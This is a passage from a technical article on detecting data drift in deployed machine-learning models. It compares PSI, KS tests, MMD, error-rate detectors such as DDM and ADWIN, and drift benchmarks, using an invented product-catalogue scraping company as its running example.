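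The KS test also needs values with a natural order, which brands and shop names lack. For such fields, TensorFlow's tool uses the largest change in any single value's share, which is 0.20 in the price example. For numbers, it uses an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each batch with the average of the two. This divergence stays finite when a value occurs in only one batch, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes.

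PSI handles the loss of a source badly. Suppose three shops supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the offers and the smallest closes, so the shares become 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. The formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero, and du Pisanie and colleagues treat the result as infinite. Other definitions skip empty groups, which gives a PSI of 0.2 × ln(1.25) = 0.045, or no substantial change under the common rule. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same change is 0.075, about 500 times what chance would explain at this batch size. Anyone installing a PSI monitor should check how its code handles an empty group.

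### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name of the index and its thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. Lewis gave the thresholds in an example and did not relate them to the number of customers or to how large a shift harms a model. Two 2025 papers on automatic retraining, Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna's *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* and Jin, Su and Zhu's *SmartMLOps Studio*, still use 0.25 as the usual limit without deriving it. Minitab's help page, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, gives 0.1 for a moderate difference and 0.2 for a severe one, and by that scale the price example has drifted severely.

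The size of the index under pure chance is known. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, build on a 2020 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. When two batches of n and m offers come from the same distribution, sorted into B bands, PSI behaves approximately like

χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom × (1/n + 1/m)

where χ² is the standard distribution for sums of squared chance deviations. With three bands and 10,000 offers in each batch, PSI exceeds 5.99 × 0.0002 = 0.0012 only 5% of the time. The price example is 200 times above that. For a shop with 200 offers and ten bands, the average PSI without any change is already 0.09, and about a third of ordinary comparisons exceed 0.10. Minitab warns that PSI tends to rise with sample size, but for batches from an unchanged population the formula implies the opposite.

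Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often PSI exceeds 0.25, a fixed limit above which a new model is required. They sorted customers into ten equally common groups and drew a million batches of each size, once with no change and once with a change whose true PSI was 0.1.

| Cases in the batch | Alarm with no change | Alarm with a true PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
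| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The false alarms at 50 cases are a fault of the rule. The missing alarms at 500 are less clearly a fault, because a true PSI of 0.1 is right at Lewis's threshold for taking any notice, and a limit of 0.25 is meant to ignore it. Near the limit, whether the rule raises an alarm depends partly on chance. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the average PSI of one altered field exceeded 0.25, but its PSI still fell below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated data sets.

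For small shops, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each batch and five expected cases in every band before relying on the χ² formula. With 200 cases and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, PSI gave false alarms in up to 6.1% of tests and the Jensen–Shannon divergence in about 4.3%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was also less sensitive, detecting 27% of the real shifts compared with 32% for PSI. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to set the limit without a formula. A program draws many artificial batches from the reference shares, computes the index for each, and sets the limit at the value that 95% of the results stay below.

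### Why a large batch flags trivial gaps

A significance test checks whether chance could explain a gap. Chance gaps shrink with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the gap needed to signal drift. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, one group's share of customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, chance produces a gap that large only 0.15% of the time, so the KS test rejects stability, although hardly any lender would consider the change important.

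Eck and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. The KS gap needed for significance at the 5% level was 0.0033 for their smallest data set, with about 332,000 rows, and 0.0005 for their largest, with 13.5 million. On 20 March 2022, one model's predictions differed from those at training time by a KS gap of 0.065 (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but the model was as accurate as before. All their KS tests were highly significant, but accuracy never changed during the few weeks they observed, so the study could not show whether a drift test would have warned of a real decline.

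They also reported the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ √(p × q), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap, and found its high values reassuring. But the measure is lenient. It is 0.97 for the price example, even though one offer in five has changed band.

One remedy is to measure the size of the change and ignore its statistical significance. Du Pisanie and colleagues divide the change in each group's share by √(p(1 − p)) and average the results, weighted by p. The change from 50% to 50.5% scores 0.01 and the price example scores 0.30. They suggest a limit of 0.1, based on their own simulations. They also propose measuring the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller share in each group. It is easy to explain to a manager, and for the prices it is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 80%.

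Potgieter and colleagues instead build a tolerance into the test. Their statistic is Σ (q − p)² / p, and it triggers an alarm only if the data would be surprising even after every share had moved by a permitted amount δ. With δ at five percentage points, 10,000 offers and the three price bands, the limit is about 0.026. A change to 53%, 30% and 17% scores 0.006 and passes, although a test without a tolerance would flag it. The price example scores 0.28 and triggers the alarm.

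The benefit of the tolerance depends on how δ is chosen. Potgieter and colleagues' suggested default is a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the batch grows. For 10,000 cases in 20 equal groups of 500, extra monitoring starts at a shift equivalent to about 15 cases in each group. This brings back the oversensitivity that the tolerance was meant to remove. A company with large batches would do better to base δ on the smallest shift that has hurt its model.

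### Two hundred tests a day

If the company tests each of the invented model's four fields separately for each of 50 shops, it runs 200 tests a day. At the 5% level, these tests produce an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on a day when nothing has changed. Investigating them at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours. In that time, one person could label 150 offers, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 92% to 84%.

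The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 200 tests, so each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is at or below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, which averages to at most about 18 days a year. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For a shop with 200 offers in each batch, the KS limit rises from 0.136 to 0.212. If the percentages of that shop's offers in the three price bands change from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40, the cumulative shares differ by 0.20 at the band edges. The uncorrected test raises an alarm, but the corrected one may not.

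The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure misses fewer real changes than Bonferroni. It sorts the 200 p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large by chance) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 / 200, and flags every test up to that rank. If a tax change moves prices in 40 shops at once, the 40th p-value only has to be at most 0.01 for all 40 to be flagged. On average, at most about 5% of the flagged tests are false alarms, provided that the tests don't depend on each other in unusual ways. When few shops have changed, the procedure is nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

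Waiting for two alarms in a row prevents few false alarms when the reference window is fixed. Each day's batch consists mostly of the previous day's offers, so a false alarm usually recurs the next day. The estimate of half a false alarm a day (0.05 × 0.05 × 200) assumes fresh data each day.

### Which past to compare with

Comparing current data with a fixed reference window, usually the training data, shows whether the model's inputs now differ from what it was trained on. A sliding window, such as yesterday or last week, is better for showing whether something has just broken, and the two comparisons can give opposite results on the same day.

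Suppose the share of offers above 200 euros rises by half a percentage point a day, while the share in the cheapest band falls by the same amount. A test against the previous day does not detect the change, because the gap is always about 0.005, far below the limit of 0.019. After 40 days, the shares have gone from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40. A test against the training data exceeds the limit on about the fourth day. A sliding window with a lag of a week also detects this drift, since the gap is then 0.035, but it would miss a drift of a fifth of a point a day.

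Sliding windows also stop detecting a fault once the faulty data fills the window. When the shop in change B switches to cents, the comparison with yesterday raises an alarm on the first day. On the second day, yesterday's prices are in cents too, so the alarm stops even though the fault remains. The same happens in change C once a sliding window contains only copies of 3 March, because every gap is then zero.

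Tests against a fixed reference window flag seasonal changes. If the model was trained on October's offers, a test against October flags Christmas gifts every day in December and garden furniture every day in April. A training set that covers a whole year avoids some of this, but each month still differs from the yearly average. The company can instead compare December with the previous December if it has kept the data. At 1% turnover a day, fewer than 3% of the previous December's products are still on sale, so the comparison works for prices and broad categories but poorly for titles. The comparison also requires the list of shops to have stayed the same.

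The limits assume that offers are independent, but offers in a catalogue are not. Consecutive batches share most of their rows, so chance gaps between them are smaller than the formula predicts. Over longer periods, shops add and remove products in blocks, such as one phone case in 300 colours, so ordinary gaps are larger than it predicts. To set a better limit, the company computes the gap between many pairs of past batches that are equally far apart, excludes periods with known faults, and uses the value that only a few pairs exceeded.

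### Changes in combinations of fields

Suppose a bug in the scraper shifts the price column down by one row, so each offer gets its neighbour's price. The prices and titles, taken separately, are the same as before, so every single-field test passes even though the rows are wrong. *Data drifting*, a set of exercises from a course on running machine-learning systems, warns that field-by-field tools cannot detect such changes and suggests maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

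MMD needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two offers are. It then compares the average similarity within each batch with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

For example, let half the offers be rings at 249 euros and half phone cases at 25 euros, and let k be 1 for two offers that agree in both fields and 0 otherwise. Two random old offers agree half the time. After the bug, if rings and cases are listed in random order, the four combinations of title and price are equally common, so two new offers agree a quarter of the time, and so do an old and a new one. MMD² is 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. On the titles alone or the prices alone, it would be zero.

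Real systems turn each offer into a list of numbers and often use the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²). The choice of σ matters because a very large width makes all offers look alike and a very small one makes them all look different. To set the limit for reporting drift, the program pools both batches, divides the pool at random several hundred times, and checks how often a random division gives a value at least as large as the original division. Two batches of 10,000 offers contain about 200 million pairs, so companies may have to test samples instead.

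Another method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The program labels each reference offer "old" and each of today's offers "new", trains a model on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on 10,000 test offers, half of them old, will stay below 50.8% in 95% of cases. Change B could raise the accuracy to about 60%, since a fifth of the new offers have prices that never occurred with such titles before. Ten walking pads in a batch would raise it by a few hundredths of a percentage point, too small a change for any test to detect. But if the program sorts the offers by how certain the classifier is that they are new, the walking pads might still appear at the top of the list, and a person can read the top 50 in a minute or two.

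This classifier must be trained without scraping dates and product numbers, because they easily identify the batch. All copies of one product must also be on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier may memorise products. Ordinary turnover still leaves traces such as new model names, so an accuracy of 60% against a reference window from six months ago may reflect only that turnover. Running the same test on two older batches six months apart shows what accuracy is normal.

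Katalay and colleagues compute a weighted sum of the KS gap, PSI, MMD, another divergence and the absolute changes in accuracy and F1-score, and retrain the model when the sum passes a limit. Because the changes are absolute, a rise in accuracy makes retraining more likely, just as a fall does. An infinite PSI from one empty band would also make the whole sum infinite, whatever the other measures were.

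### Predictions and learned representations

The tests above also work on the model's output. The company compares the share of offers in each predicted category, or the distribution of confidence scores, with the reference window. This takes at most two tests per shop and doesn't flag input changes that leave the output the same, such as "free delivery" in every title. Change B shows up if the model starts classifying phone cases as laptops because they look more expensive. Changes C and D don't show up, because the inputs look the same.

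Changes in the data can cancel each other out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two fields that change at once, one raising customers' predicted risk and the other lowering it, so the average predicted risk stays the same. If 300 offers wrongly leave a category and 300 others wrongly enter it, the category's share is also unchanged. Predictions can also shift without drift in the monitored inputs. In one of Eck and colleagues' data sets, the predictions shifted most on 14 March, when those inputs showed no drift and the forecasts were no less accurate.

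A KS test needs values that can be ordered, so a neural network first turns each title or photograph into a list of numbers, called its learned representation. Similar items get similar lists. The exercises in *Data drifting* use CLIP, an OpenAI model that produces 512 numbers for each picture or text. Testing each number separately at the 5% level would produce about 26 false alarms per comparison, so MMD or the old-versus-new classifier is a better choice for these lists.

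The choice of network matters for change A because the frozen product classifier learned only what separates its own categories, so it may place walking pads among walking boots. A general language model is more likely to place them near treadmills. Neither network helps a batch test much when only ten of 10,000 offers are walking pads. A program can instead measure each title's distance to the nearest training title and list the offers furthest away.

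### Error rates on labelled samples

Only labels reveal change D. Suppose people label a random 100 offers a day. The drift detection method (DDM) of Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, follows the error rate p after each label, together with its standard deviation:

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

where i is the number of labels so far. The program remembers p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches that lowest p plus two of the lowest s, and declares drift at three. The company then retrains on the examples since the warning. On census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have drifted, the method never raised an alarm.

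Suppose the model has had an error rate of 8% for 60 days, or 6,000 labels, when change D doubles it to 16%. The lowest s is about 0.35 points, so the drift level is about 9.05%. The running average needs roughly 580 more labels, or six days, to trigger the alarm. After 200 days without drift it would need about 1,000, because it covers the whole history, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's first monitor does. Gama and colleagues designed the method for models that learn continuously and receive the right answer after every prediction, and restarting after each drift keeps that history short. If a frozen model stays accurate for a year, the history is longer and the alarm is slower.

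ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this by forgetting. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than a limit, it drops the older part and reports a change. In its simplest form the limit is

ε = √( (1/2) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n / δ) )

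where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. With 6,000 old labels and δ at 5%, the simple formula needs about 1,250 new labels to detect the rise from 8% to 16%. A refined version, which also uses how much the errors vary, needs about 540, and it still needs about 540 after 200 quiet days.

A single planned comparison needs about 130 labels to detect the same fall in accuracy, if the old accuracy is known exactly. ADWIN needs about 400 more because it checks after every label and the time of the change isn't known in advance. It can also monitor streams without labels, such as the daily share of missing prices in each shop, but each added stream produces more false alarms.

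## Experiments on deliberately altered data

Formulas such as ADWIN's give the delay a detector should have if its assumptions hold. Researchers measure the actual delay by deliberately altering good data. In the invented catalogue, an engineer could take 60 past days without known faults, multiply one shop's prices by 100 from day 40 onwards, and run a drift test over the whole period. Any alarm before day 40 is false, an alarm on day 42 means a delay of two days, and no alarm means a miss. Repeating this with other shops and starting days gives a detection rate. If the test catches 40 of 50 such changes, the rate is 80%, give or take 11 points.

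When researchers alter data deliberately, they know what changed, so they can count how many changes a detector catches and how many it misses. They cannot do this on live data, where a month without alerts may mean that nothing changed or that the detector missed a change. Altering the data themselves also lets researchers change one thing at a time, for example the correct answers but none of the inputs.

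### Damaged images

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018, *Failing Loudly*) examined which tests detect a shift from the fewest examples. They compared untouched and altered images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They added noise at three strengths, rotated, shifted and zoomed the images, removed images of one class, and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Most of these alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. The samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and each experiment ran on five random splits of the data.

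An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most methods first reduce it to a few numbers. The table shows the share of all simulated shifts that each of five methods detected at the 5% significance level.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's ten class probabilities, one KS test each | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one KS test each | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
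| 32 numbers from an untrained compression network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| The classifier's chosen class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that tells old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall also required the least extra work for anyone who already runs a classifier, because the class probabilities it uses come with every prediction. Lipton and colleagues had proved that predictions reveal label shift, and in these experiments the predictions revealed other shifts too. The researchers were surprised that many separate KS tests, even with the Bonferroni correction, did about as well as MMD, which tests all the numbers together.

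These averages mix strong and faint changes. With 10,000 images, the best method detected every strong distortion but only 10% of the shifts with the faintest noise. Detection also depended on the share of images altered: with 1,000 images, the method detected 84% of the shifts that altered every image and 54% of those that altered one in ten. Change B, the switch to cents, alters a fifth of the catalogue, but walking pads (change A) may be one offer in 1,000, a far smaller share than any tested in this experiment.

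Rabanser and colleagues also tried to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They picked the images that the old-versus-new classifier rated most likely to be new, then used the true labels to measure the original model's accuracy on them. In one case, a model trained on photographs of one side of 100 objects received photographs of the other side. The tests clearly detected the change, but the model was as accurate as before. A company could do the same with a few dozen labels, but this would measure accuracy only on the newest-looking offers, which can be much worse than accuracy on the whole catalogue.

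The tests flagged a shift even in the unaltered MNIST data, between the original training and test sets, which people usually treat as a random split. They did so because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right and those in the test set are more open.

### The same tests on 137 million rows

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this work and then moved to a real shop's data. They reran the KS test on raw pixels, the KS test on random projections, and MMD, and their detection rates were on average within three to five percentage points of the published ones. They did not rerun the test on class probabilities, so they did not check the main 2018 result.

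Their second experiment used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. Of its 158 single-number columns, 148 contained only zeros. The researchers kept the other ten and added a made-up label. At first the label was "yes" if a product collection resembled its starting product in pictures. Later, in some rows, it was "yes" if the two resembled each other in text. The researchers split the table into 50 batches and began introducing the new rule around batch 30. Once the change was complete, the label flipped in about 26% of rows in the strong version and about 1.4% in the weak version.

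A fast approximation of MMD detected the strong change in 80% of the altered batches and raised false alarms in 3% of the unaltered ones. It detected a sudden change in the first batch to which the new rule fully applied. When the change was gradual, it missed 6 of 21 altered batches, probably the early ones. It never detected the weak change. A second measure, which compares the data along random directions, detected 83% of the strongly altered batches, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

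The three tests that had worked on images failed here. The column-by-column KS test raised an alarm in every batch, altered or not. The researchers blame two columns of identification numbers, one with 5.9 million different values. They sampled from the start of each batch, where these numbers differed from the reference sample by a KS gap of about 0.20 every time, while the flipped labels produced a gap of only about 0.06. They did not rerun the test without these columns, so the diagnosis is likely but unproven. A stricter limit wouldn't have helped, because the statistic did not rise with the size of the change. KS tests on scraped tables should leave out product numbers, or at least use samples that are both drawn at random.

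Two details of the setup helped the successful test. Pullu and colleagues set its alarm limit from unaltered batches of the same table but left the other tests at their default limits. All five tests could also read the new label as a column, so the result doesn't contradict the proof that change D, the move of smart rings to electronics, cannot be detected from inputs alone. A company that already had the right category for every row could simply count the model's errors instead of running such a test.

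### Detectors that watch the errors

DDM and ADWIN do count errors, and two groups tested them in 2026 on altered or artificial streams of labelled cases. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) first show how much the result depends on the model that makes the errors. They ran the same detectors on the same gradual drift, once with naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and once with a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. CUSUM, the third detector in the table, adds up how far the error rate rises above its usual level.

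| Model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Cases until detection | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Growing tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Growing tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Growing tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

A common summary score that combines the three columns ranks DDM first with naive Bayes and last with the tree. At 100 labels a day, ADWIN's delay of 518 cases is about five days, and DDM's delay of 2,689 is almost four weeks. But both models keep learning after every case, so their errors fall again on their own after a drift, and a slow detector can miss it. A frozen model's errors stay high, so fewer drifts should go undetected.

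Iovine and colleagues then ran ten detectors on 16 data streams with known drift dates. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a fixed number of cases after the change, and they did not penalize repeated correct alarms. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, were more reliable but slower. Gradual drift was harder for nearly all of them to detect.

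Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, altered real data instead of generating it. They took seven public data sets, on subjects such as electricity prices, weather and forest cover, and shuffled the rows to remove any existing drift. From a random point onwards, they then reordered the columns, dropped every row above the median of one column, renamed one class as another, or removed some rows from one class. They repeated each experiment 50 times.

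A scraper produces reordered columns when a site redesign makes it swap the brand and title fields. The table shows the average ranks of four of the 14 detectors when the change was sudden, with 1 as the best.

| Detector | Watches | Columns reordered | High values dropped | Class renamed | Class thinned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
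| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 6.0 |

ABCD(X), which reads only the inputs, ranked first on every data set when the columns changed places. It ranked nearly last when a class changed its name, as follows from the proof about change D. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors without labels do better on changes in the inputs, but ABCD(X) also ranked nearly last when half of a column's values disappeared, which is an input change too. An input monitor that detects a scrambled table may therefore still miss that a shop has stopped selling its expensive products. The published tables give only ranks, so they don't show how often even the best detector was right.

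The two benchmarks disagree on some detectors. Page–Hinkley scored respectably in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark but was among the worst in Cerqueira and colleagues', whatever its settings. Iovine and colleagues left all detectors at their default settings, while Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each one on the other six data sets, which improved most detectors. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a detector without trying it on one's own data.

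### An inspector that needs few labels

All of these error monitors need the right answer for every case. In *Time to Retrain?*, a project with the telecoms company Ericsson, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) tried to detect drift using the right answers for fewer than 1% of cases. Their detector, CDSeer, trains a second model, the inspector, and measures how often the inspector disagrees with the model in use.

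1. Both models classify every new case.
2. A program sorts the latest 1,000 cases into groups of similar ones, with at least ten cases to a group where possible.
3. An expert labels one case from each group, and may swap it for an easier one from the same group.
4. The program keeps the last 15 labels, copies them to similar cases among the 1,000, and retrains the inspector on the result.
5. A Page–Hinkley test follows the rate of disagreement and raises the alarm when it climbs.

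After the right answers change, the inspector learns the new ones but the frozen model does not, so their predictions begin to differ. The researchers compared CDSeer with Page–Hinkley on fully labelled data and with ECHO, an earlier detector that requests labels when its own models are unsure. The times of the drifts were known in three of the data sets. One contained a month of Ericsson's network traffic, during which equipment upgrades twice changed the signs of congestion. The other two, SEA and Sine, were artificial. Precision is the share of alarms that corresponded to real drifts, and recall is the share of drifts that were detected.

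| Data | Detector | Precision | Recall | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Ericsson | ECHO | 14% | 100% | 48% |
| Ericsson | CDSeer | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
| SEA | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | ECHO | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA | CDSeer | 62% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Sine | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
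| Sine | CDSeer | 48% | 80% | 0.6% |

On the Ericsson data, ECHO raised six false alarms for each correct one. CDSeer raised about four for every ten correct ones and used 99% fewer labels, a large gain for a company that pays for labels. The evidence is thin, though, because each of these data sets contains only two drifts and the percentages are averages of five runs. The model's accuracy on the Ericsson data rose only from 96.6% without a detector to 96.8% with CDSeer. Fewer than 4.1% of the cases were congestion, so a model that never predicted congestion would score about 96%.

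Three further data sets, on electricity prices, rainfall and failed computing jobs, had no known drift dates, so Pham and colleagues treated the alarms of a Page–Hinkley test on a never-retrained model as the true drifts. By that standard, CDSeer's precision was 15% to 30%. On the computing jobs it found 36% of the drifts, compared with 75% for ECHO, which used labels for 92% of the cases. These figures measure agreement with the Page–Hinkley test, so they can't show which detector was right when the two disagreed.

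The researchers also tested CDSeer on two neural networks, which they had trained beforehand with published code and data. CDSeer needed labels for about 1% of the cases. One network judged whether film reviews were positive. Halfway through an experiment on new reviews, after the first 2,000, the researchers reversed every label. This is the largest change possible with two classes, and a subtle change would have been a better test. CDSeer missed the reversal in one of five runs, so its recall was 80%.

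For the invented company, labelling 0.6% of 10,000 daily offers means 60 labels a day, or an hour's work. That should be enough if a new category list moves 8% of the catalogue. If it moves only the 20 smart rings, each window of 1,000 offers will contain about two of them. That is too few to form a group of ten, so the expert may never see one.

### Breaking single fields

The four alterations in the benchmark above include only one that looks like a scraper fault. Research on data quality has a wider choice. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* tests a set of quality scores

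 by damaging a table of hospital records on purpose. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) lists six kinds of error, among them a wrong unit, which divides the values of two numeric columns by 100. The scores fell steadily as the number of errors rose. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) puts typing errors, blanks, swapped cells and noise into 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells of ten clean tables, to compare programs that look for errors.

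Errors scattered at random over a table are a poor imitation of a website redesign, which damages every row of one shop from one day on. *CURED* (2026) demonstrates an error generator that lets the user choose the type, rate and placement of errors. Errors can fall at random, depend on another column, or depend on the damaged value itself. Change B depends on the shop column. A scraper that cuts "1,249.00" off at the comma damages only prices of 1,000 euros or more, so that error depends on the value. Random errors are therefore the wrong test for either fault.

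### From a broken field to a loss of accuracy

An engineer who detects a broken field still doesn't know how much harm it does. Leest and colleagues, whose work on counterfactual testing showed how a failed join can look like a real drop in use, adapt the injection experiment to measure this harm. Their six-step method involves damaging old labelled data in the same way as today's data and measuring the effect on the model.

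1. The pipeline records how it produced each row, for instance whether a join succeeded, how old the stored copy was, and which version of the code ran.
2. A program compares these records with those of an earlier, labelled period to find out which part of the pipeline changed.
3. It reproduces the fault on the old rows. If age is now missing in 60% of rows, it blanks age in the old rows until the rates match and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does.
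4. It gives more weight to old rows that resemble today's population, judging the resemblance only by columns that the fault did not touch.
5. It runs the model on the damaged, reweighted rows and scores the predictions against the old labels. The score estimates today's accuracy.
6. It repeats step 5 with one fault undone. The difference estimates what repairing that fault would gain.

For change B, the engineer would multiply that shop's prices by 100 in 1,000 old labelled offers. If the model gets 920 right before this alteration and 870 after it, the engineer can estimate, without labelling any new offers, that repairing the unit would recover about five points of accuracy.

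Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public tables, the music-streaming data, taxi trips and loans. The populations in these data already differed between periods or regions, and they added six faults: a missing field, a failed join, an activity table that had stopped updating for one or two weeks, a processing delay of up to 20 minutes, a changed mapping or scale in one field, and a code update that altered several fields in half of the rows. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, in estimating the model's accuracy.

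| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, missing data | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Streaming, stale data | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Streaming, changed mappings or units | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 12 public tables, missing data | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 public tables, changed mappings or units | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

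The combined method also had the smallest error in all but a few of the other comparisons. One exception was the F1-score on the loans with missing data, where assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error.

A simulated 12-week run on the streaming data shows how the repair estimates help decide which faults to fix. In week 6, a join was failing for many users, but fixing it would have gained little, and a changed payment code in another field mattered more. In week 9, correcting a wrong currency unit was by far the most valuable repair. The method identified it but underestimated the gain. Without the reweighting in step 4, it would have recommended against the repair. In week 12, restoring the stale activity data would have lowered the F1-score.

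The main limit is that the researchers specified for the method which faults they had introduced. When they left out some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse with each omission, and they did not test what happens if an engineer names the wrong fault. The method also assumes the old labels are still correct, so it can't detect change D. In week 8 of the simulated run, the share of users who left nearly doubled and the model's score dropped sharply, but the estimate missed it. A scraping company can log the age of a cached page or the version of its selector, but it has no log from the shop of when prices switched to cents.

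### Are artificial changes too clean?

Cerqueira and colleagues raise the standard objection that artificial drifts are often unrealistic and that results on them may not carry over. Their remedy keeps real rows but shuffles them, which removes seasons and trends along with unknown drift. A detector tested this way never has to distinguish a fault from a seasonal change such as Christmas, so its false-alarm rate will be lower than it would be in a shop.

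Trendyol's table includes a real change of the kind that shuffling removes. Batch 25, well before the planted change, produced a spike in all eight scenarios. Its product collections were 19% larger than in the reference data and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, while the neighbouring batches were normal. The fast version of MMD correctly detected this change, but the scoring counted it as a false alarm because the researchers had planted nothing there. It was probably the only alarm among the 29 batches with no planted change.

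Defenders of deliberately altered data reply that with any other method, researchers have to guess whether drift really occurred. Pham and colleagues had to rely on another detector to decide this. Some researchers instead retrain the model at each alarm and check whether predictions improve, but a good score may then reflect the model's ability to learn rather than the detector's accuracy. I find the defense convincing for missed drift but much less so for false alarms.

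A detector that misses a clean, deliberately introduced change is unlikely to catch a messier real one. How often it raises false alarms depends on ordinary variation in the data, which the experiment removes.

A company can measure a detector's false alarms and the share of faults it catches using its own past data. It first runs the detector over a year of unaltered batches in their original order, and someone investigates each alarm. It then plants faults in the same batches by multiplying one shop's prices by 100, swapping title and brand, and replacing 20 days with copies of the day before. The copied days are a useful check because they should set off only the count of new offers, not the comparisons of values. A year of ordinary ageing can't be planted this way because nobody knows in advance what shops will start to sell, so measuring how well the detector handles it requires dated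 data.

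## Experiments that train on one period and test on the next

Researchers measure how fast a frozen model loses accuracy when nothing breaks by replaying dated records in chronological order. With a year of stored offers, an engineer at the invented company would train the product classifier on January to June, freeze it, and score it on each month from July to December. The differences between months are changes that really happened, such as new products and new wording.

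The usual test on a random split hides this ageing because it puts walking pads that arrive in October in both the training and test data. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the difference on six tasks with dated records. The second column of the table corresponds to the usual test, and the third to real use. Scores are accuracies, except for deaths, where they are AUROCs.

| Task | Train on earlier years, test on earlier years | Train on earlier years, test on later years | Train on all years, test on later years |
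|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Sex of a pupil in a yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |

The last column shows whether the later cases are simply harder. For research papers from the preprint site arXiv, accuracy falls by 7.8 points between the earlier and later years. A model that has also trained on later years recovers 6.2 of them, so most of the fall comes from a lack of recent training examples. Yao and colleagues write that the check worked on every task, but the model trained on all years did worse at predicting returns to hospital.

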